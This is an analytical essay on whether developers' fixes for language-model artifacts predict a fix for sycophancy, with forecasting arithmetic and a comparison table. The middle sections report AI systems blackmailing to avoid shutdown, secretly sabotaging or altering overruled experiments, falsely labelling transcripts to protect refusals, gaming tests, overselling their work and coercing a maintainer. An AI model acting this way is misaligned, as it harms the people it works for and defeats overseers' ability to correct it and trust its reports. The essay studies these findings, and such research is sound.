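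OpenAI has reported large reductions in *hallucination*, the confident statement of things that are false. A grader with web access checked answers to three sets of difficult prompts: conversations heavy with facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60 per cent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. The lighter GPT-5.6 Luna improved by over 60 per cent on the professional questions and about 30 per cent on the others. Shorter answers explain some of the fall in the share of responses with an error, but far from all of it. If each claim has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 15 lowers its chance of containing an error only from 33 to 26 per cent. OpenAI also counts errors per claim. It says the results don't reflect how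 common errors are in real use, and claims only that errors have become less frequent, which the results support. OpenAI attributes part of the gain to better use of the sources the model finds, so a test without web search would help to show how much the model itself has changed.

A coding model *special-cases* tests when it writes a program that passes the known tests without solving the problem. If a test checks that the list 3, 1, 2 comes back sorted, the program might always return 1, 2, 3. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases". When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, it reported that the new models took shortcuts of this kind 65 per cent less often on tasks that invite them. That figure covers only a chosen set of tasks, and the cause is hard to remove. Special-casing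 earns the reward whenever passing the tests does, so new coding tasks with weak tests can teach the habit again. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) present several successful methods of alignment training, but they expressly don't claim that these would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it.

*Agentic misalignment* is harmful action that a model takes for reasons of its own while working as an autonomous agent. In the best-known test, a fictional company plans to shut the model down, and the model can blackmail an engineer. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. Leike wrote that agentic misalignment "went to essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on, and Anthropic's public post *Teaching Claude why* reports a perfect score for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic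 says that it has eliminated the behaviour from its production models. Kutasov and colleagues caution that Claude Opus 4.5's zero rate on the current tests does not guarantee the same result in every situation. The evidence is weakest for the earliest of these models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, because they are the only production models that Anthropic trained on invented scenarios much like those in the test. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, so its fix was conditional.

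### Anthropic's search for the cause of blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's rewards for good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it, it might have spread from training for other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap. They settled on the gap, which was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model apparently did what its pretraining text, including science fiction, suggests an AI would do in a dramatic story. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

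The researchers then compared remedies on Sonnet 4, using the average misalignment rate across scenarios of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave in similar scenarios lowered the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with more data.

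Another dataset matched the best of these results with one twenty-eighth as much text, although it was quite unlike the test. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, with no tools and no threat to the assistant. This was in effect a test on a held-out family of prompts, since training in one kind of situation improved behaviour in another. The model trained on this dataset also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on imitations of the test.

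Anthropic has used such methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, which makes the later scores of zero more informative than the first ones. The later scores are still open to doubt, because those models may have read about the blackmail scenario in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by running their experiments on models whose pretraining predates the scenario's publication. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, after which the model was both less aware and less misaligned. This is evidence against the suspicion that the good scores come mainly from recognising the test.

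Some of the gains also survived further training. Models trained on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude kept their lead through a later round of reinforcement learning. But that round rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas a relearning test would reward the opposite, so the result shows only that more safety training doesn't undo the fix.

If the diagnosis is correct, Anthropic had to fill a gap in the safety training rather than switch off a faulty reward. A gap can open again when people start using models for work that the safety training doesn't resemble, even if no one makes a mistake in the rewards.

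### Newer scenarios and one real incident

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps. They invented new situations, refined them until some models failed, and then ran each model 20 times. In one situation, the model is a research agent that has objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. The five Claude models never did so in their 100 combined runs, but in 39 of them they blocked or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team. Opus 4.7 intervened in 2 of its 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13.

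In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether a second model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the second model, a Claude, had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.8 gave the false label in 74.4 per cent of calls, compared with 3.3 per cent when the consequences were reversed. In the first condition, it still gave the false label in 16.7 per cent of calls when explicitly allowed to decline. The difference between the two conditions is good evidence that the consequences influenced Opus 4.8's labels. The lower rates of other companies' models are harder to interpret, because the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

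The researchers were searching for failures, so these figures don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. They do show that how well the evidence supports a claimed fix depends on the claim's wording. There is good evidence that Claude no longer blackmails people in these tests, but not that "agentic misalignment is essentially zero" if the term covers a model that acts against its instructions to promote its own view of what is right, as it does for Lynch and colleagues.

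Evidence from real use is mostly anecdotal. Lynch and colleagues recount that a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that can give a model broad permissions on someone's computer. We don't know which model the agent used, so we can't count the incident against any developer's fix, but it shows that coercion by agents also happens outside tests set in invented companies.

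### Eight artifacts compared

The table also includes calculator hacking, which OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 lists a test for by name. Each behaviour in the table is one that a developer had publicly treated as unwanted and for which it had announced a remedy, reported a lower rate or published a test. Sycophancy itself was excluded, and cases were chosen regardless of whether the remedy worked. Many other artifacts would meet these criteria, and all eight cases come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the table can't show what share of fixes succeed. "Not tested" means that no public result was found, though the developer may have unpublished ones.

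| Artifact | Better test score | Confirmed in use | Holds under new prompts | Internal or relearning evidence | Cause removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Not tested | No: rose again in GPT-5.5; no count for later models | Not tested in later models | Not tested | Reported, but too late for GPT-5.5 |
| Em dashes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested without an instruction | Not tested | Not tested |
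| Length bias | Yes: shorter answers on HealthBench, with higher scores | Not tested | Mixed: slightly longer answers on HealthBench Professional | Not tested | Not tested |
| Over-refusal | Yes in 2024; no figure for 2026 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hallucination | Yes: error rates down by roughly 60 per cent | Not tested | Partly: three sets of hard prompts | Not tested | Not tested |
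| Special-casing of tests | Yes in 2025, on chosen tasks | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Agentic misalignment | Yes: zero on the original scenarios | Not tested | No: other unauthorised actions in new scenarios | Partly: estimates of the effect of evaluation awareness | Partly: known gaps in safety training filled |
| Calculator hacking | Yes: simulation forecast a fall of about 85 per cent | No: tripled with GPT-5.4 | Not tested | Not tested | Cause identified; removal not confirmed |

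## How does the choice of fixed artifacts bias the argument about sycophancy?

Of the eight artifacts just compared, six have a better published test score, and none has a published result confirming that it became rare in real use. A writer could use this record to predict that developers will soon fix sycophancy or that they won't, depending on what the writer counts as a fix and which artifacts the writer includes.

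### The argument in premises

The optimistic argument has four steps:

1. Cheap fixes have worked on most of the unwanted habits that post-training gave to language models.
2. Sycophancy is one of these habits.
3. So a cheap fix will probably work on sycophancy.
4. A habit that a cheap fix can remove is shallow, so today's sycophancy is weak evidence that more capable systems will seek approval.

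An easy fix is something like a few thousand new training examples or a corrected reward. An approval-seeking system would do whatever makes people think well of its work, including deceiving them. Such a system would be more dangerous running a company's accounts than working as a chat assistant. Someone can accept the forecast in step 3 but reject step 4, which is a claim about why models flatter people.

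Leike's *Alignment is not solved* makes the best case for step 1. He recalls that the first models with heavy reinforcement learning had alarming faults. OpenAI's o1 often deceived in tests, its o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 set records for deception. In 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic, but the memo "didn't age well". Later Claude models did better in automated audits, in which one model tries to draw misbehaviour out of another and a third judges the transcript. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time. Anthropic dealt with agentic misalignment using some worked examples, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model. Leike's main lesson is that simple interventions are very effective. His record is more persuasive than a list of repaired verbal tics, because companies were scaling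 up reinforcement learning throughout, which he had feared would make the faults worse.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes a probe that detects markers of sycophancy inside a reward model. Penalising those markers in the reward made several open models less sycophantic. Developers can also tell graders to mark down open flattery, since people can usually recognise it.

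The best form of the argument is therefore narrower than the four steps. If a reward accidentally favoured a fault that people can recognise in a transcript, the fault usually becomes much rarer once a developer corrects the reward. Open sycophancy is such a fault, so it will probably become much rarer. This version doesn't cover subtle sycophancy, which graders often miss, and it doesn't establish step 4.

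### Replies from Hubinger and others

Two months before Leike's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, set out a contrary view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He agrees with the optimists that current models are pretty well aligned, and he expects developers to train away faults that are easy to detect. On a scale of difficulty drawn up by his colleague Chris Olah, he compares that task to building a steam engine. But he thinks alignment as a whole may be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that the faults fixed so far are little evidence against this.

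His reason is that these faults were easy to find. The models wrote their bad reasoning down, misbehaved openly, and did so in scenarios researchers could invent. He expects two harder problems. People won't be able to check the work of systems smarter than they are. And developers will train models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, which reward gaining resources and influence. Such training could produce agents that have their own long-term goals and hide them. In early 2024 he put the chance that this kind of training would be catastrophic at 20 to 25 per cent, and he writes that developers have barely begun it.

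Leike agrees with more of this than the argument's optimistic conclusion suggests. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects improving a model to feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports a more confident view from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. This requires developers to notice their failures, and Hubinger expects that they will stop being able to.

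In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt challenged step 1 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, hid problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. When he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a new design, it wrote new versions of most functions but never made the program use them, so the existing tests passed trivially. It then described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Greenblatt calls the general pattern *apparent-success-seeking*. He admits that it is more common in his own use because he often gives models very hard tasks and lets them work alone for a long time. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a middle position. He writes that models become better aligned as they become more capable,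 but that dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to deliberate attacks remain partly unsolved.

All five are writing about misalignment in general. Leike doesn't mention sycophancy, and Hubinger mentions it only when describing an experiment. Anyone who cites Leike as evidence that sycophancy is easy to fix, or Hubinger as evidence that it is hard, has therefore added step 2. Shapira and colleagues and *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* discuss sycophancy directly, but their claims are about how its causes work and don't depend on what happened to other artifacts.

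### What is sycophancy a case of?

To turn past cases into a forecast, we need a rule. A common one is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that fixes succeed at an unknown rate θ, that every value of θ between 0 and 1 was equally plausible at first, and that k of n past fixes succeeded. The probability that the next one succeeds is the average of θ, weighted by how well each value fits the record:

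∫ θ^(k+1) (1 − θ)^(n−k) dθ / ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dθ = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

With no past cases, the forecast is 1/2, and each success raises it. The rule applies only if the new case is like a random draw from the same population as the old ones.

Sycophancy fits into several groups of artifacts, and its forecast depends on which group is used. As a habit of style, it belongs with goblins and em dashes. Neither has a published test score showing improvement, so the forecast is 0.25. As a habit that people's preferences reward, it belongs with length bias, whose score improved, so the forecast is 0.67. As a source of false statements, it belongs with hallucination and calculator hacking, whose scores both improved, so the forecast is 0.75.

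Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The probability of an event can change with how we classify it, and every event fits many classes. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises for other informative theories of probability as well as for frequentism, the theory it is best known as an objection to. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief must still decide which facts about sycophancy the belief should depend on. Hájek takes conditional probability as basic, so the chance of a fix given that a habit came from post-training and the chance given that users enjoy it are different quantities. A forecaster still has to choose which one to act on.

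Companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that annoy users, but mild flattery often pleases users. A forecast based on faults that users dislike will therefore probably be too optimistic about whether mild flattery will be fixed.

Daniel Kokotajlo criticises loose use of such forecasts in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). Taking the *outside view* originally meant setting aside the details of a case and using statistics from a class of similar cases, called a reference class. Kokotajlo found that people were also applying the phrase to many other methods, including trusting experts, extrapolating trends and dismissing ideas that sound weird. By his rough estimate, only 20 per cent of uses involved a reference class. People then gave the other methods credibility that only the original method had earned. He also distinguishes reference classes from analogies,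 which can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities.

By that distinction, the argument that sycophancy will be fixed because other artifacts were is an analogy. Eight artifacts from two companies, with different causes and different kinds of evidence, are not a sample from a well-defined population. Kokotajlo thinks analogies have their uses, and this one gives some reason for optimism, but it deserves less trust than a good set of statistics.

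### A lenient standard of "fixed"

Suppose two people agree on the same eight artifacts and differ only in how they define "fixed." One counts six as fixed because their test scores improved, and the rule gives a forecast of 7/10, or 0.70. The other also requires the artifact to be rare in real use and counts only two, which gives a forecast of 3/10, or 0.30.

The real counts are further apart. In the table below, the lower forecast counts every missing result as a failure, and the higher one counts it as a success. Mixed or partial results under new prompts count as not meeting the standard, and the partial internal evidence on agentic misalignment counts as a missing result.

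| Standard | Met | Not met | No result | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better test score | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Confirmed in real use | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| Holds under new prompts | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Internal or relearning evidence | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.10 to 0.90 |

Only the weakest standard supports a confident forecast. Even under that standard, one of the six successes is calculator hacking, which became more common in real use. The forecast of 0.70 is also imprecise, because with 6 successes in 8 cases, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate runs from about 40 to 93 per cent.

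A lenient standard for "fixed" does the most harm when the word changes meaning during the argument. Better test scores in step 1 support only a claim of better test scores in step 3, but step 4 requires something much closer to elimination.

A test score can also improve because the test has become too easy. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their abilities. As models improve, a fixed set of tasks becomes easier for them, so the misbehaviour rate may fall on the test while staying the same on the hardest work people now give them. He notes that Claude Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models.

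Pessimists can make the opposite mistake by counting a fix as failed if even one goblin remains. Every fix would then fail, because no finite test can show that a behaviour never occurs. The record would be 0 of 8 whatever developers did, so it would provide no evidence about sycophancy.

### Listing artifacts because of how they turned out

Even with a fair standard, the list itself can be biased. Suppose that there are 20 artifacts and developers have fixed 8 of them, or 40 per cent. A writer who remembers success stories lists each fixed artifact with probability 0.9 and each unfixed one with probability 0.3. On average,

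fixed artifacts listed = 8 × 0.9 = 7.2

unfixed artifacts listed = 12 × 0.3 = 3.6

share fixed = 7.2 / (7.2 + 3.6) = 67 per cent.

For a writer who collects failures, the probabilities are reversed. The list then has 2.4 fixed artifacts and 10.8 unfixed ones, so only 18 per cent of it is fixed. In general, the odds that a listed artifact is fixed equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two listing probabilities. The first writer's ratio is 3, which turns odds of 2 to 3 into odds of 2 to 1. A longer list doesn't correct this bias. With 2,000 artifacts and the same probabilities, the first writer would still find about 67 per cent fixed.

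Both kinds of writer have plenty of examples to choose from. Companies announce improvements when they launch a model, but they have less reason to announce that an old fault remains. The eight artifacts compared earlier probably lean towards success as a result, because a fault that a company noticed and ignored could not have met the conditions for inclusion.

Users and critics, on the other hand, write about faults they can still see. Some successful fixes never become public. *Alignment is not solved* mentions that Anthropic mitigated most of the deception in early versions of Claude Opus 4 before releasing the model. A list made from user complaints would omit faults fixed before release, and so would underestimate how often fixes succeed.

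### Calling persistent faults "fundamental limits"

A writer can also improve the record by reclassifying failures. If a fault survives several attempts to fix it, people may begin to call it a fundamental limit of language models. Writers who then stop counting it as a training artifact remove a failure from the record but keep the successes. Adding two of the problems that *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes as partly unsolved, dishonesty and vulnerability to attack, would change the test-score record from 6 of 8 to 6 of 10 and lower the forecast from 0.70 to 0.58.

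Leaving a case out can be legitimate. Vulnerability to attack, for example, may have little to do with post-training, and in that case it is weak evidence about habits that came from rewards. But a writer who excludes a persistent fault because it began in pretraining must also exclude fixed faults that began there, such as agentic misalignment, which Kutasov and colleagues traced to stories in the pretraining text.

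The opposite move is to call a fault superficial as soon as a developer fixes it. If a fault counts as "easy" because it was fixed, no fix can be evidence that the remaining faults are easy too. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* comes close to this when it describes every fault so far as the easy version, but it avoids circular reasoning because it says what makes a fault easy. A researcher can check most of these criteria before anyone attempts a fix, including whether the model writes its bad reasoning down and whether a tester can bring the behaviour out with an invented scenario. A tester can easily bring out open capitulation this way. A model that quietly leaves out the one criticism an expert needed to hear is a harder case, because a grader may need to know more than the expert to notice the omission.

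### One artifact or five?

The number of cases depends on how broadly we define an artifact. Under the broad definition that Lynch and colleagues use, agentic misalignment is one artifact, and developers haven't fixed it, because Claude models still intervened without permission in new scenarios. That gives 0 fixed out of 1 and a forecast of 0.33. Someone else could split it into five artifacts. Newer Claude models avoid three of these in the original tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing a colleague), but unauthorised intervention and false labelling remain. That gives 3 fixed out of 5 and raises the forecast to 0.57 without any new evidence.

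Splitting also makes related cases look independent. Anthropic used the same safety training against blackmail, sabotage and framing, so their joint improvement is closer to one success than to three. Counting it as three successes in three cases, rather than one in one, raises the forecast from 0.67 to 0.80. The same error can make the record a pessimist cites look worse. The overselling, early stopping and concealed cheating in Greenblatt's account could count as three failures, but he suspects that poor grading of hard-to-check work causes all of them. Counting three failures in three cases, rather than one in one, lowers the forecast from 0.33 to 0.20.

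Whether two behaviours belong together is partly an empirical question. Vennemeyer and colleagues could change agreement and praise separately, which is a reason to count them as two artifacts. Hubinger describes an experiment with a different result. Researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about an imaginary "reward model sycophant", then trained it to show some of the properties listed in the documents, and it acquired the others as well. The researchers planted this concept, so we can't infer from the experiment how sycophancy is organised in an ordinary model. But it shows that a model can learn a set of approval-related habits as one character, in which case a fix that removed only one habit might leave the source in place.

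For sycophancy, a forecaster should at least separate open agreement with false claims from subtle forms such as withheld criticism. Developers already have training methods and benchmarks for open agreement. A single forecast for both forms would be too low for open agreement, too high for withheld criticism, or both.

### Fixes that have had no time to fail

A recent fix usually looks successful because nobody has yet trained the next model. Suppose a developer has repaired eight artifacts. The two older repairs both failed at the second release after they were made, and the other six have each lasted through one release. Counting those six as successes gives a record of 6 out of 8, from which the rule of succession estimates a 0.70 probability that the next repair will succeed.

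The repairs look less durable when failures are counted per release. The two old repairs went through two releases each and the six new ones through one each, so there were 10 chances to fail and 2 failures. If the risk is the same at every release, each repair has a 20 per cent chance of failing at the next one and about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of lasting through five. The share of repairs that are still fixed today therefore doesn't measure how likely a repair is to last through the next five models.

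The assumption of constant risk may be wrong. A repair that removes the cause could become less likely to fail with each release it lasts through, while one that depends on a single dataset could fail whenever someone replaces the data. There are too few cases to estimate which kind of repair is more common.

Recent faults create the opposite bias. Counting the goblins as a failed repair would be unfair, because the repair came too late for GPT-5.5 and no public count exists for a model that had the repair from the start. Likewise, Greenblatt was describing models only months old. His list shows that Anthropic hadn't fixed those faults yet, which is weaker evidence than years of failed attempts would be.

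### Why a cheap fix doesn't show that the habit was shallow

If the record were free of bias and showed that low-effort fixes make artifacts rare, step 3 would be well supported, at least for faults like those in the record. Step 4 would still need another argument, because a developer can make a behaviour rare by suppressing it. Suppression is evidence that the behaviour is *manageable*, meaning that developers can keep it at a low rate. To show that it was *shallow*, they would have to show that little of the underlying tendency remained.

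In a footnote to *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as smart and as good at working alone. If being easy to change proved that a disposition was shallow, then Claude's good behaviour would be shallow too, and a little training in the other direction would remove it. So optimists can't dismiss the bad habits because they are easy to change and still treat the good ones as deep. Leike's observation does support the claim that whoever controls the training has a great deal of control over the behaviour.

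There is a further problem with step 4. Suppose that a model does have a general tendency to seek approval, and that a developer starts penalising flattery. Flattery no longer earns approval, so we should expect this model to stop flattering as well. For example, say that a cheap fix would make flattery rare with probability 0.9 if flattery is only a surface habit, and with probability 0.7 if it comes from a general tendency. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should then move to

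0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 56 per cent

for the surface habit. The fix worked, and it hardly changed the answer. The two probabilities are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both explanations predict success.

Better evidence would come from behaviours that the two explanations predict differently. A developer could penalise only open flattery and measure whether the model exaggerates its success on long tasks that graders can't easily check. If flattery was a surface habit, the exaggeration should stay about the same. If the model seeks approval more generally, the exaggeration might grow, because the model has lost one way of getting approval. The comparison would need a control model given an equal amount of unrelated training. A relearning test would also help.

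None of this shows that today's models have a general tendency to seek approval, and the fact that flattery was fixed is little evidence either way. Redwood Research describes behaviour that looks somewhat like such a tendency, but Greenblatt himself suspects that it comes mostly from a jumble of learned habits, without a single coherent goal.

### How to make a fairer forecast

The most useful remedy is to choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. A forecaster could list every unwanted behaviour named in the system cards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in the first half of 2025, or draw a random sample if the list were too long. Before looking up what happened to each behaviour, she would write down how to separate one behaviour from the next, what result would count as a fix and how long it must last. She would record missing results as missing. This method would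 include faults that companies mentioned once and then forgot, but it would leave out faults they removed before release, unless they publish those too.

Lowering the forecast a little doesn't reliably correct for the bias in a convenient list. Center on Long-Term Risk warns about adjustments of this kind, in which people pick one bias, correct for it by intuition and ignore any that point the other way. A writer who has used both a list of company announcements, which exaggerates success, and a list of complaints, which exaggerates failure, can't tell by intuition which error is larger.

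The next remedy is to match cases by cause. Deference to claims in a prompt begins in pretraining and capitulation begins mostly in post-training, so they need separate forecasts. For capitulation, the closest cases are the four artifacts that a reward apparently encouraged: goblins, length bias, special-casing and calculator hacking. Three of these have a better test score and the fourth has no result, so the forecast for a better score is between 0.67 and 0.83. Two have failed in real use and two have no result there, so the forecast for confirmation in real use is between 0.17 and 0.50. For deference, the only close match is agentic misalignment, and one case barely changes a forecast. Matching makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them, so a forecaster should show the result with and without it.

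A forecast should also state its standard or, better, give a probability for each of several. In April 2026, for example, Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that the faults he had found would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45 per cent chance that they would be virtually eliminated, and thought it very likely that similar faults would persist on tasks that are very difficult to check. Quoting only one of these estimates could make his forecast seem more optimistic or pessimistic than it was.

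We hardly need other artifacts to predict whether sycophancy can meet the weakest of these standards, because OpenAI's early measurements on real users already showed a large fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5. This direct evidence is stronger than any number of examples from other artifacts, such as the goblins. Other artifacts would be most useful for predicting whether a reduction in sycophancy lasts, extends to unfamiliar conversations and survives further training, but developers have seldom published those results for them.
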